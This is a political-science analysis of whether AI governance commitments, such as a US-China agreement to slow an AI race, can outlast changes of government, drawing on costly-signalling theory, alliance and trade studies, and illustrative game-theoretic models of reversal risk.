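Governments can also try to show their intentions through costly signals, which are statements or actions whose costs would deter an insincere government from copying them. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts these signals into four kinds by when the signaller bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the signaller does later. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies the four kinds to AI.

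| Kind of cost | When the signaller pays | Examples from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens later | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
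| Reducible costs | At once, but the signaller can recover the cost by keeping the promise | More interpretable AI models, alternative design principles |

CSET describes the sender of a costly signal as facing a penalty for backing down. A change of government replaces the sender, so each kind of signal needs a second test, which is whether backing down still carries a penalty after the leader who sent the signal has left office.

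Tying hands, or making a promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking, loses most of its force when the government changes. Voters cannot remove a leader who has already gone, and they have less reason to blame a successor for a predecessor's promise. *Costly signaling*, a December 2023 op-ed by Owen Daniels of CSET, discussed Biden's executive order on AI and stressed the importance of clear signals in AI policy. Thirteen months later Trump revoked the order without going back on any promise of his own. Some of the penalty may remain if foreign governments hold the whole country responsible, but not if they use leader-specific punishment, which gives each new leader a fresh start.

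Sunk costs can make a commitment cheaper for a successor to continue, although they do not deter the successor from abandoning it, because the money cannot be recovered either way. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 10 to build and 1 a year to run, and a new government that expects three years in office values its work at 3 a year. That government would not build the laboratory, because it would gain only 6 after running costs. But if the laboratory already exists, the government gains 2 a year by keeping it open. Sunk costs therefore help a commitment survive a successor who is lukewarm about it, but not one who is hostile.

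Installment costs fall due after the signal, so a successor government may have to pay many of them. Quek's main example is a nuclear base abroad. He cites $384 million for the special infrastructure at European airbases and estimates that a single base costs about $260 million a year to maintain. If dismantling a base costs more than maintaining it, a new government has reason to keep paying. But if it can simply stop paying, the signal has a time-inconsistency problem, and Quek notes that the sender may need tied hands to support the signal. Most of the AI examples seem to have this weakness, because a new government can switch off a monitoring system or stop sending inspectors at little expense.

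Reducible costs can bind a successor if breaking the promise would mean losing something valuable. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy the chips. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating gains 2 points in the first year, so the threat of losing chips worth more than 2 points would deter even a leader who had not made the promise and cared nothing about later years.

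A deposit like this works only while the government cannot take it back. If the return date is fixed, a successor could wait until then to cheat. Patell and Guest also warn that a country with powerful AI might grow so rich that it would not miss the deposit, or might recover the chips by force. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. *Decoding Intentions* gives milder examples, and a successor would lose much less by abandoning them. For instance, an interpretable AI model remains useful to a government that breaks its predecessor's promises.

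In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal made a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did when costs were low. The experiments tested whether people believed a signal, but not whether a later leader would act on it.

### A successor who made no promise

In Fearon's account, leaders incur audience costs when they retreat from their own public stand. A successor who drops an inherited promise has not gone back on his or her word, and may even have campaigned against the promise. The first leader's audience costs therefore do not automatically pass to the second, even though both represent the same state.

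McGillivray and Smith's model closes part of this gap because its leaders lose office for what they do, regardless of what they have said. A successor who breaks an agreement while the other country is still keeping it counts as a cheat, just as the leader who signed it would. But a successor who openly withdraws gives the other country time to stop cooperating too. Both countries then leave the agreement together, and under the model's rule, voters have no reason to remove anyone. A treaty with a notice period, such as the four months that Finke recommends, would allow this kind of exit.

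The model also assumes that everyone in a country wants the same thing from the agreement. A new leader differs from the old one only in having a clean record, which is why a change of leader restores cooperation so easily. Suppose instead that the new leader is a hawk who gets only 1.5 from mutual restraint but values office at 6, while voters still get 3 from restraint. Cheating now gains the leader 3.5, so the leader will keep the agreement if 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.5, which requires a δ of at least about 0.37. With δ at 0.4, accountability restrains even the hawk. But if voters have come to value restraint no more than racing, they gain nothing by replacing the hawk, and the threat of removal disappears. It also disappears if voters do not regard dropping a predecessor's promise as cheating, which researchers can examine with survey experiments.

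A government that expects a hostile successor can choose a form of agreement that is harder to leave. In *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, Mattes (2012) compares defence pacts, which commit future leaders to close military cooperation, with consultation pacts, which leave them more discretion. She expected a government to prefer a defence pact if possible successors had different views of the alliance, if it thought it would soon lose power, and if the disadvantages of binding itself were not too great. Data on alliances from 1945 to 2003 supported this. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, by contrast, incumbents choose weak treaties because these help them win elections.

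Mattes's finding shows that governments try to bind their successors, but not that they succeed. A defence pact can create joint plans and shared forces that a new government would have to dismantle. If an AI agreement consisted only of a joint pledge to test models, a successor that opposed it would have nothing comparable to undo.

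## The view that interests, not promises, decide what lasts

Governments keep most of the international agreements they sign. Some political scientists think this is weak evidence that government promises are credible, because a government may keep a promise only when it wanted to do the same thing anyway. On this view, a commitment lasts while it suits the leader's supporting coalition, and the promise itself has little effect on what the government does.

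### Why a good record proves little

By the mid-1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that states usually comply with treaties, that threats of punishment have little to do with it, and that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of means or unexpected social and economic change. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states usually comply but reject the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters. They argue that most treaties require only slight changes in behaviour, so states gain little by cheating and nobody needs to threaten them.

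They compare a government's choice of what to promise to a school orchestra's choice of music. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 percent has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras that lost rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

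Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. If a country would have tested 80 percent of its most capable AI models anyway and promises to test 85 percent, the promise has a depth of only five percentage points.

Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In one example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation could not protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. Where leaders change often, leader-specific punishment is therefore too brief to protect more than shallow agreements, unless voters also remove leaders who cheat.

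Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second allowed total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, countries violated the far more ambitious Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s many times. The treaty allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers were closer to 36,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically.

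Three treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain this way. They eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, greatly reduced conventional forces there and cut strategic nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, all without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such agreements exist, but suggest that these may be shallower than they look, because the comparison is with the earlier behaviour of a Soviet system that had disappeared. That reply is weakest for the missile treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before it broke up. If sceptics can decide afterwards that a state no longer wanted what it gave up, no successful agreement could count as evidence against their view.

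### The selection problem in numbers

The same difficulty affects any count of promises that outlast a government. Suppose a government makes 12 AI pledges. Nine are easy to keep, because any likely successor would do the same things without a pledge. Three are hard to keep, such as a duty on developers to submit their models for testing. A new government keeps all nine easy pledges and drops two of the three hard ones.

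Ten of the 12 pledges (83 percent) have survived, but nine of those ten were costless, so their survival doesn't show whether a pledge can bind a successor. Only one of the three costly pledges survived. If the first government had made 18 costless pledges instead of nine, and all of them had survived, the overall rate would have risen to 19 out of 21, or 90 percent, but the costly pledges would have been no safer.

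Even one in three may be an overestimate. The new government may have kept the third burdensome pledge because circumstances had made it easy to keep, in which case the promise did not bind it either. A rival deciding whether to pause its own AI programme in return for a similar pause needs to know how often burdensome pledges survive, and the survival rate for all pledges could badly mislead it.

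### Policies that gain defenders

If promises have little force of their own, something else must explain why some policies last for decades. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik follows American reforms in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airline deregulation after they became law. He argues that reforms last when they destroy the old arrangement of officials and interest groups around a policy and change the politics of the issue. In *How to sustain reforms* (2008), Kelman describes Patashnik's cases as reforms for the general public that lacked the support of powerful interest groups, a description that also fits most AI safety rules.

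Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had a better start. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits. The programme has been a great political success, though it did not lead to coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped for.

A policy is most vulnerable before it has gained defenders. Kamarck, who ran the Clinton administration's programme to reform government, argues in *Reinventing Reform* that reform is almost always unpopular at first because it disrupts existing power, and that the people who introduced it have often left office by the time it produces results. Biden's executive order on AI had less than fifteen months to gain defenders before Trump revoked it.

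### Building a policy to resist its opponents

Politicians who expect to lose office can also protect a policy from the start. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that a group in power can design a government agency but may lose control of it to opponents after the next election. The group may therefore write detailed rules into law, staff the agency with professionals who will guard their independence, limit political oversight and give the courts a larger role.

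In the United States these protections tend to last, because many people can block a new law. In a parliamentary system, where the government usually controls the legislature, the next government can repeal them more easily. The protections also make an agency less effective and reduce its creators' control over it, so not every government will want them.

De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, examines how this choice depends on a party's chances of winning. Where few people can block a policy change, parties are most likely to cooperate when elections are most uncertain. In the 2001 working paper, de Figueiredo also finds that when one side usually wins, only the weaker side insulates its programmes.

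To see why, suppose in a simplified example that each of two parties has a programme worth 3 a term to itself and −1 to the other party. If they leave each other's programmes alone, each gets 2 every term. If each scraps the other's programme whenever it takes office, the party in office gets 3 and the other gets −1. A party with an even chance of winning each election then averages only 1 a term, so both have reason to leave the programmes alone if they care enough about later terms. A party that wins 80 percent of the time averages 2.2, so it prefers that each scrap the other's programme.

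Suppose insulation fully protects a programme but lowers its value by 1 a term. The weaker party would otherwise lose its programme in 80 percent of terms, so insulation saves it an average of 2.4 a term and is worthwhile. The stronger party would save only 0.6, less than the 1 it would give up.

The Biden administration had reason to protect its AI rules from reversal by a later president, but Congress did not pass a comprehensive AI law. *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance?*, published by the think tank Brookings before the election, warned that AI policy was particularly vulnerable to a change of president because it relied so heavily on executive powers.

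### The case for continuity in American AI policy

If interests decide what lasts, AI spending should survive most changes of government. Universities and companies will defend their research money, and builders, energy firms and chip makers gain from new data centres. Rivalry with China should also persist, because leaders of both parties can win support by opposing China.

A duty on developers to test their models and report the results has much weaker support, because a few companies bear the cost while the benefit is spread thinly across the public. Such a duty can be expected to last only if some organised group gains from it. That group might be companies that sell testing, security agencies that want early warning of dangerous capabilities, or a large developer that can comply more cheaply than its smaller rivals.

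Several writers have described a similar pattern in American policy. Thierer (2020), of the Mercatus Center, a generally pro-market research centre, argued that Trump largely continued Obama's approach to AI. Obama said in 2016 that government should invest heavily in research and regulate with "a relatively light touch". Trump's 2019 order on AI prioritised research spending and training, and his budget office told agencies not to hamper innovation needlessly. Both governments relied mainly on voluntary standards and official guidance, an approach that Thierer traces to Bill Clinton's 1997 internet policy.

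The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* (2024) extended the argument to Biden. Trump's first administration had restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei through a rule that covers some foreign-made goods. In October 2022, Biden's administration used the same rule in much broader limits on China's access to advanced chips. The institute expected either candidate in 2024 to continue export controls, but thought Trump might repeal the requirement that AI developers test their models and report the results. Brookings also expected export controls to continue, and thought that ending the reporting requirement would be the most significant effect of cancelling Biden's order.

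IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the duty to submit safety-test results ended with the order. The forecasts were therefore right on this point, but it was not hard to predict, because Trump had already promised to cancel the order on his first day.

*Winning the AI Race?* (Hine and Floridi, 2025) argued that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued a strategy of American leadership that several administrations had shared. It found that the plan was new mainly in its cultural politics, such as a demand for "ideologically neutral" AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that Trump's rules for the government's own use of AI largely followed Biden's. At least 57 agencies had appointed a chief AI officer by July 2024, so people inside the government already had a reason to defend these rules.

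Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) disputes the wider claim of continuity. A shared wish to lead in AI can conceal disagreement over whether safety standards should govern the effort. An Ipsos poll cited in Box's *The Road Ahead for U.S. Policy on Artificial Intelligence* found that over 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported standards for testing whether AI systems are safe. The reporting duty ended anyway, as one would expect if broad support has little effect without an organised group behind it. However, people can support testing standards without wanting to compel companies to report their results.

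Rivalry with China is also too general to predict specific policies, so a chip company cannot infer from lasting rivalry that a particular export control will last. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes competition with China as a source of continuity between presidents, but it also says that Trump's government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then allowed them again. The reversal was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease limits on rare earth exports. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an administration that accepted more commerce between American and Chinese AI providers while trying to win the AI race.

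The selection problem applies here too, because successive presidents wanted to fund AI research and stay ahead of China. Continuity in those policies shows that they shared goals, but not that any of them could bind a successor with different goals.

### When institutions change interests

Interests can change, and a policy can create the groups that later defend it. Medicare had no beneficiaries until Congress created the programme. A legal duty to test AI models could likewise create a testing industry and public officials whose careers depend on testing. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons, 1998) describes how theories developed in which international law and institutions matter, in contrast to the realist belief that power and self-interest explain most of what states do.

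Rules on oil pollution from ships offer a test. From 1954 to 1978, international limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea had little success. A new convention then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect, even though the equipment was expensive and reduced cargo space. Scholars who doubted the need for enforcement regarded this as a success for their approach. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. The convention changed what shipowners wanted to do, but it needed a serious penalty to do so.

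Governments must still be willing to adopt penalties. Downs and colleagues suggest that in trade, leaders choose penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them break the rules when an industry's demand for protection is strong. They also acknowledge that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have promoted cooperation more than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution, but they object that policymakers know much less about how to bring about such changes.

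This reply is more convincing for treaties than for domestic policy. Medicare gained its defenders by paying for their health care, without threatening anyone. A programme that gives AI researchers free computing power could win support the same way, but a rule that only imposes costs on developers would take longer to win support and might not survive the next election.

### What would count against each view

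All three views can explain why Trump revoked Biden's order. Biden's commitment did not bind him, he had promised voters he would cancel the order, and the reporting duty burdened an industry that wanted lighter regulation. Cases in which the explanations conflict would be better tests.

The claim that no government can bind the next would be hard to defend if successors regularly kept burdensome commitments they had openly opposed, because repeal was too difficult or the consequences of a breach would have been too severe.

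Trust in accountable governments would be misplaced if democracies dropped burdensome promises as often as dictatorships did. It would also be misplaced if voters were as willing to support a leader they knew had broken a promise as one who had kept it, whether the leader or a predecessor had made the promise.

The interests view would be wrong if burdensome duties on AI developers often survived a change of coalition even though no organised group gained from them. It would also be wrong if commitments regularly collapsed under new leaders who had the same backers as their predecessors and faced the same circumstances. To test the view, researchers would have to identify the winners and losers before the government changed, because afterwards they could always find some group that gained from whatever survived.

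## How much risk of reversal an agreement to slow an AI race can bear

If China thought a later American president would probably drop an agreement to slow AI development, it might do better to break the agreement first. Adding the risk of reversal to the yearly prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much risk such an agreement can bear. The calculation is only an illustration, since its payoffs are invented and it is not taken from a published study.

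### The same risk every year

One of the two countries is a democracy whose government breaks the agreement with probability *r* in any year. The other, its rival, has a lasting government that chooses each year whether to keep the agreement. As before, each country gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A single breach ends cooperation for good, and the rival gives next year's payoff 0.9 times the weight of this year's.

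If the rival keeps faith, there are two possibilities each year. With probability 1 − *r*, the democracy also keeps the agreement, so the rival gets 3 and faces the same choice a year later. With probability *r*, the democracy breaks it. The rival then gets 0 that year and 1 in every later year, and those later years are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. If *V* is the total value of keeping faith, then

*V* = (1 − *r*)(3 + 0.9*V*) + 9*r*, so *V* = (3 + 6*r*)/(0.1 + 0.9*r*).

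If the rival breaks the agreement now, it gets 5 this year, or 1 if the democracy happens to break it in the same year, and 1 in every later year:

5(1 − *r*) + *r* + 9 = 14 − 4*r*.

With no risk of reversal, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. As the risk rises, the value of keeping it falls much faster than the value of breaking it, because a reversal ends all later cooperation. The two values are equal when 3.6*r*² − 6.2*r* + 1.6 = 0, where *r* is the yearly risk of reversal, so the agreement can bear a risk of up to about 32% a year.

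This result depends on cheating being worth only 5. Near the end of an AI race, a year of unrestrained work while the other side holds back might settle who wins, which would make cheating worth more. If cheating is worth 10, breaking first gives the rival 10(1 − *r*) + *r* + 9 = 19 − 9*r*, and the highest risk of reversal the agreement can bear falls to about 12% a year.

| Yearly reversal risk | Value of keeping faith | Value of breaking first if cheating pays 5 | Value of breaking first if cheating pays 10 |
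|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 | 14.0 | 19.0 |
| 10% | 18.9 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
| 20% | 15.0 | 13.2 | 17.2 |
| 30% | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| 40% | 11.7 | 12.4 | 15.4 |

The higher payoff from cheating violates McGillivray and Smith's condition that mutual cooperation be worth more than the average of cheating and being cheated. Here that average is 5 and cooperation is worth only 3, so the two countries could in principle do better by taking turns to cheat. The illustration assumes they can't, because a country that lets its rival race alone for a year may never get its own turn. The 12% limit would be the same even if cheating paid 10 in only one critical year and 5 in all the others. McGillivray and Smith consider a one-year jump of this kind, without reversal risk, and find that with their payoffs it raises the δ needed for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.875.

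The rival's patience matters just as much. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, which gives the next round a weight of 0.8. A rival that gave next year the same weight could bear a reversal risk of only about 2% a year if cheating were worth 10.

### When the risk arrives with an election

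American presidents take office on a known date every four years, so the risk of reversal probably varies from year to year. In a second version of the game, the agreement cannot be reversed for three years and then has a probability *q* of being reversed in the fourth, when a new president may take office. The payoff from cheating is still 10.

Let *W* be the value to the rival of keeping faith at the start of a changeover year. If the agreement survives, the rival gets 3 that year and in each of the next three, worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + 2.187 = 10.317. It then faces another changeover, which has a weight of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. If the agreement fails, the rival gets 0 that year and 9 from the later years of racing. So

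*W* = (1 − *q*)(10.317 + 0.6561*W*) + 9*q*, or *W* = (10.317 − 1.317*q*)/(0.3439 + 0.6561*q*).

In the year before a changeover, the rival can be sure the democracy will keep the agreement. Keeping it is then worth 3 + 0.9*W* to the rival, and cheating is worth 10 + 9 = 19. The rival keeps the agreement only if *W* is at least 17.8, so *q* can be no higher than about 32% per changeover.

Above that limit, the rival breaks the agreement the year before the new president arrives, when cheating is certain to yield 10. In the changeover year, the democracy may break the agreement too, in which case cheating yields only 1. The rival would therefore comply in that year unless *q* were above about 48%. Wolford's models of war include a similar incentive to act before an unwelcome successor takes over.

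The rival tolerates less risk of reversal when it knows the date a reversal could happen. It would accept a steady risk of 12% a year, which adds up to about 40% over four years, but no more than 32% if all of the risk falls in one known year.

When the risk of reversal is above the limit, cooperation also fails in earlier years. If the democracy's current government expects the rival to cheat in the last year before a changeover, it will stop cooperating that year too. The rival then has nothing to lose by cheating a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year until neither government has a reason to sign. McGillivray and Smith mention that their model could hold elections only every fourth year, but they leave this out because it adds few substantive results. That is reasonable in their model because a new leader always restores cooperation, but it would not be if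 the new leader might end it.

The White House changed party after five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. If that rate continued, and if only presidents from the other party ever dropped the agreement, the rival could accept a 45% chance that such a president would drop it.

### Forgiveness, notice and a second unreliable government

All these limits assume that one reversal ends cooperation permanently. Under leader-specific punishment, the rival would lose only one presidential term of cooperation, with payoffs of 0, 1, 1 and 1 before the next changeover. The limit would then rise from 32% to about 53%.

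This works only if the democracy is less forgiving. If every new president forgave the rival's earlier breaches, the rival could cheat in the year before each changeover, collect 10 instead of 3, and start afresh with the next president. In McGillivray and Smith's strategy, foreign leaders, including new ones, refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated and is still in office. China abolished its limit on presidential terms in 2018, so a Chinese leader who cheated could face a very long punishment.

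Notice periods also help, though less when the temptation to cheat is high. If the democracy has to announce that it is leaving, the rival can stop holding back at the same time and get 1 instead of 0 in the year of the reversal. When the yearly risk of reversal is constant, notice raises the highest risk the agreement can bear from 32% to 44% if cheating yields 5, but only from 12% to 14% if it yields 10. Notice does not restore later cooperation, which is most of what the rival loses in a reversal.

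The rival's government may be unreliable too. If each side has an independent 10% chance of dropping the agreement in any year, the agreement has a 19% chance of ending that year. The rival's present government also gains less by keeping an agreement that its successors may abandon. If those successors would withdraw openly, with the same yearly probability that the democracy breaks the agreement, and cheating yields 10, the agreement can bear a risk of just under 7% a year from each side.

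### How long a breach can stay hidden

A new American president would probably abandon an agreement in public, perhaps after promising to do so in the campaign. A secret AI project in China could be much harder to spot. In the illustration, each side learns of a breach within a year. If the democracy took two years to detect one, the rival could collect the payoff of 10 twice, and the steady yearly risk of reversal that the agreement could bear would fall from 12% to about 2%.

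Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect in their model of two developers. When a developer can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, a longer delay lets it build a larger lead before its competitor responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips with built-in controls, suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. In the illustration, halving the payoff from cheating, from 10 to 5, would raise the annual risk of reversal that an agreement could bear from 12% to 32%, so well-designed technical controls could make up for a good deal of political instability.

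*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI systems, but their computing power continues to double every six months. The time a secret project would need to catch up with the leader therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

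In Gan's main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2. A country caught in time gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches just under one in three. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to maintain that chance, which makes monitoring more expensive. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never begin.

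In the main example, the agreement therefore lasts less than half a presidential term, even though neither country changes its government. Gan calls the payoffs and monitoring costs illustrative, and the model leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

Gan's formulas can also show how a change of government might affect the agreement. In the example, both governments put the risk of catastrophe from an open race at 40%. Suppose the leading country elects a government that puts it at 30%. Racing is then worth 1.3 to that government instead of 1, so it gains only 1.2 from cooperating instead of 1.5 and will pay less for monitoring. The agreement now lasts about 12 months instead of 18.9, although neither country has cheated and the other government still puts the risk at 40%.

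A handover of power could also slow the response to a breach. Gan calculates that if the leading country takes two months to restart its programme after discovering a secret advance, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. More than ten weeks pass between an American presidential election and the inauguration, and an outgoing president might hesitate to restart an AI race during that time.

### What players did when the president changed

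In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, dice decide American elections, and the designers adjust the odds for the state of the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference. Each team can take only two policy actions per turn. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players acting as the US government sometimes used theirs before an election solely to win another term or to elect a successor from the same party. A change of party could be more disruptive late in the game, when the most powerful systems were within reach, if AI had become a major political issue.

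Players also broke agreements without an election. In the few games that produced a deal to slow AI development or to develop it jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Facilitators made cheating easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Some governments acted strongly on AI safety early in a game but turned to other goals while still in office. Nobody playing an AI company chose to delay the most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

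These games support the idea that the temptation to cheat grows towards the end of a race. They are less informative about American politics, because 21 of the 43 games took place in Britain and only seven in the United States, and players' portrayals of Republican presidents varied widely. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 games. The facilitators do not report how often a new president dropped an agreement, so there is no rate to compare with the 32% limit.

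### AI timelines and terms of office

The current US presidential term ends on 20 January 2029. If the decisive period of AI development is over by then, one president will have made all the important US decisions, and a successor's views will matter much less. If that period comes in the 2030s, an agreement may have to survive several elections.

Some forecasters expect AI far more capable than any human to arrive soon. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends a course of action called Plan A, it would arrive in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments intervened. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, presents Plan A as a proposal rather than a prediction in a July 2026 interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In 2019 the designers of the game Intelligence Rising deliberately made its AI progress faster than their own median forecasts,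 and later found the faster pace surprisingly accurate.

The length of the decisive period matters as well as its date. Gan cites published forecasts for the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the slow ends of the forecasts, which leave only a 10% chance of a longer wait, range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If such a period began at a random point in a presidential term, its chance of including an inauguration would be

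- 19% if it lasted 9 months,
- 38% if it lasted 18 months,
- 90% if it lasted 3.6 years.

A period of 15.5 years would include at least three inaugurations.

A short timeline does not make an agreement safe. If the race will be over before 2029, the gain from cheating may already be 10 rather than 5, and few years will remain to punish it. If the race is likely to run slightly past the inauguration, the temptation to cheat is greatest in 2028 because of the election calendar, while the present government is still in office.

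A successful agreement also lengthens the timeline, so it has to survive more elections. Under Plan A, the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause the most advanced work in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inaugurations in January 2033 and January 2037 fall between the deal and the end of the pause. A president who first took office in January 2029 would have to leave by January 2037, so at least one successor would have to continue the pause.

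If each of those inaugurations carried a 32% risk of reversal, the agreement would have only a 46% chance of surviving both. The rival in the illustration would still be willing to comply, because it gains from each year of cooperation even if the agreement later fails. People who want the pause to last until 2040 need much better odds. A 90% chance of surviving both inaugurations would require a risk of no more than about 5% at each.

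The plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* depends heavily on one leader, a hypothetical "wise statesman president" who proposes a joint regulatory system to China. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the United States "is not a unitary executive machine". Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. Friedman presents these as obstacles to adopting the plan, but some would also hinder a later president who wanted to abandon it.

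*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes holding back superintelligent systems until developers can build them safely, however long that takes. It acknowledges that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, that verification could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. At every election while the agreement lasted, a presidential candidate could campaign against it on any of these grounds. Even if the risk of reversal were only 10% at each inauguration, the agreement would have a 41% chance of ending by the fifth.

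## How often promises outlast the leaders who made them

In the illustration, when the gain from cheating was 10, an agreement to slow an AI race could survive a reversal risk of up to 12% a year, or 32% if all the risk fell at an inauguration. Governments have not been making AI promises long enough for anyone to measure the real risk. Political scientists have much longer records of other promises, including military alliances, trade relations and American executive orders.

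### Alliances and votes at the United Nations

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They asked whether countries left alliances before the scheduled end date after a new leader took office with a different supporting coalition from the previous leader's. Non-democracies were more likely to leave early after such a change, but it had no effect in democracies.

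If no government could bind the next, democracies should have been the less reliable allies, since they change leaders so often. The interests view correctly predicts what happened in non-democracies, but the view that accountable governments keep their word fits the democracies better. However, the main parties in the democracies may have agreed about their alliances. If both feared the same enemy, the alliance would have survived a change of government even without institutions to protect it.

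The study also measures only whether alliances formally survive, so a government that stays in an alliance but has no intention of fighting for its ally counts as reliable until a war comes. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that when war did come, states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 percent of the time. That figure cannot be converted into a yearly risk, because it counts occasions on which an ally had to act. It may also understate how reliable alliances are in general, since aggressors have reason to attack countries whose allies look unreliable.

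The durability of an agreement between the United States and China depends on how often each country's supporting coalition changes, as well as how likely each change is to end the agreement. Suppose a democracy brings in a new supporting coalition every eight years, with a 10% chance each time that it drops the agreement, while an autocracy does so every 25 years with a 50% chance. The average risk is then 1.25% a year from the democracy and 2% from the autocracy. The autocracy would be the less reliable partner, even though it would look steadier for decades.

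*Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) uses votes in the UN General Assembly, which cover a much wider range of issues, to test whether countries vote differently after a change of leader, and whether this depends on the new leader's supporters and on domestic institutions. Much as with alliances, a new supporting coalition changes votes more in non-democracies than in democracies. When a leader who depends on a small group of supporters loses power, the country's votes also tend to move back towards a neutral position relative to the United States. That can reduce hostility between enemies but also weaken a friendship.

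Voting is a poor proxy for commitments that demand a lot from a government. A vote usually obliges a government to do very little, and the Assembly's agenda changes from year to year, so a country can appear to have changed its position when only the questions have changed. The results are more relevant to political declarations on AI, which are about as easy to abandon as a voting position, than to a pause in development.

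International pressure does not seem to stop new leaders from changing policy. Matthew DiLorenzo, a political scientist at Old Dominion University in Virginia, and Bryan Rooney studied votes in the UN General Assembly. According to the university, they found that changes of leader had consistent effects on voting across a wide range of international conditions. This weakens the case for expecting rivalry with China to hold American AI policy steady whoever is president, though a UN vote is easier to change than a defence strategy.

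### Trade is less stable than it first appeared

In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, McGillivray and Smith (2004) tested their theory of leader-specific punishment using data on trade between pairs of countries. They found that trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed, but that a change of leader reduced trade in autocracies.

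They then looked at pairs of countries whose trade had fallen well below its historical level, which they treated as a sign of poor relations. In these cases a new autocratic leader tended to restore trade, while a new democratic leader made much less difference. We would expect this if other countries had been punishing the old autocrat and were willing to start afresh with the successor. Such slumps were less common between two democracies than between other pairs of countries, as the theory predicts.

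However, private firms do most of the trading in many countries, so the trade figures reflect more than government promises. A coup or economic collapse that topples an autocrat could also reduce trade without anyone deciding to break an agreement. Formal trade complaints reflect government decisions more directly, and they show a similar difference. States are more likely to file complaints, and to face them, after a change of leader, and the effect is much larger in non-democracies.

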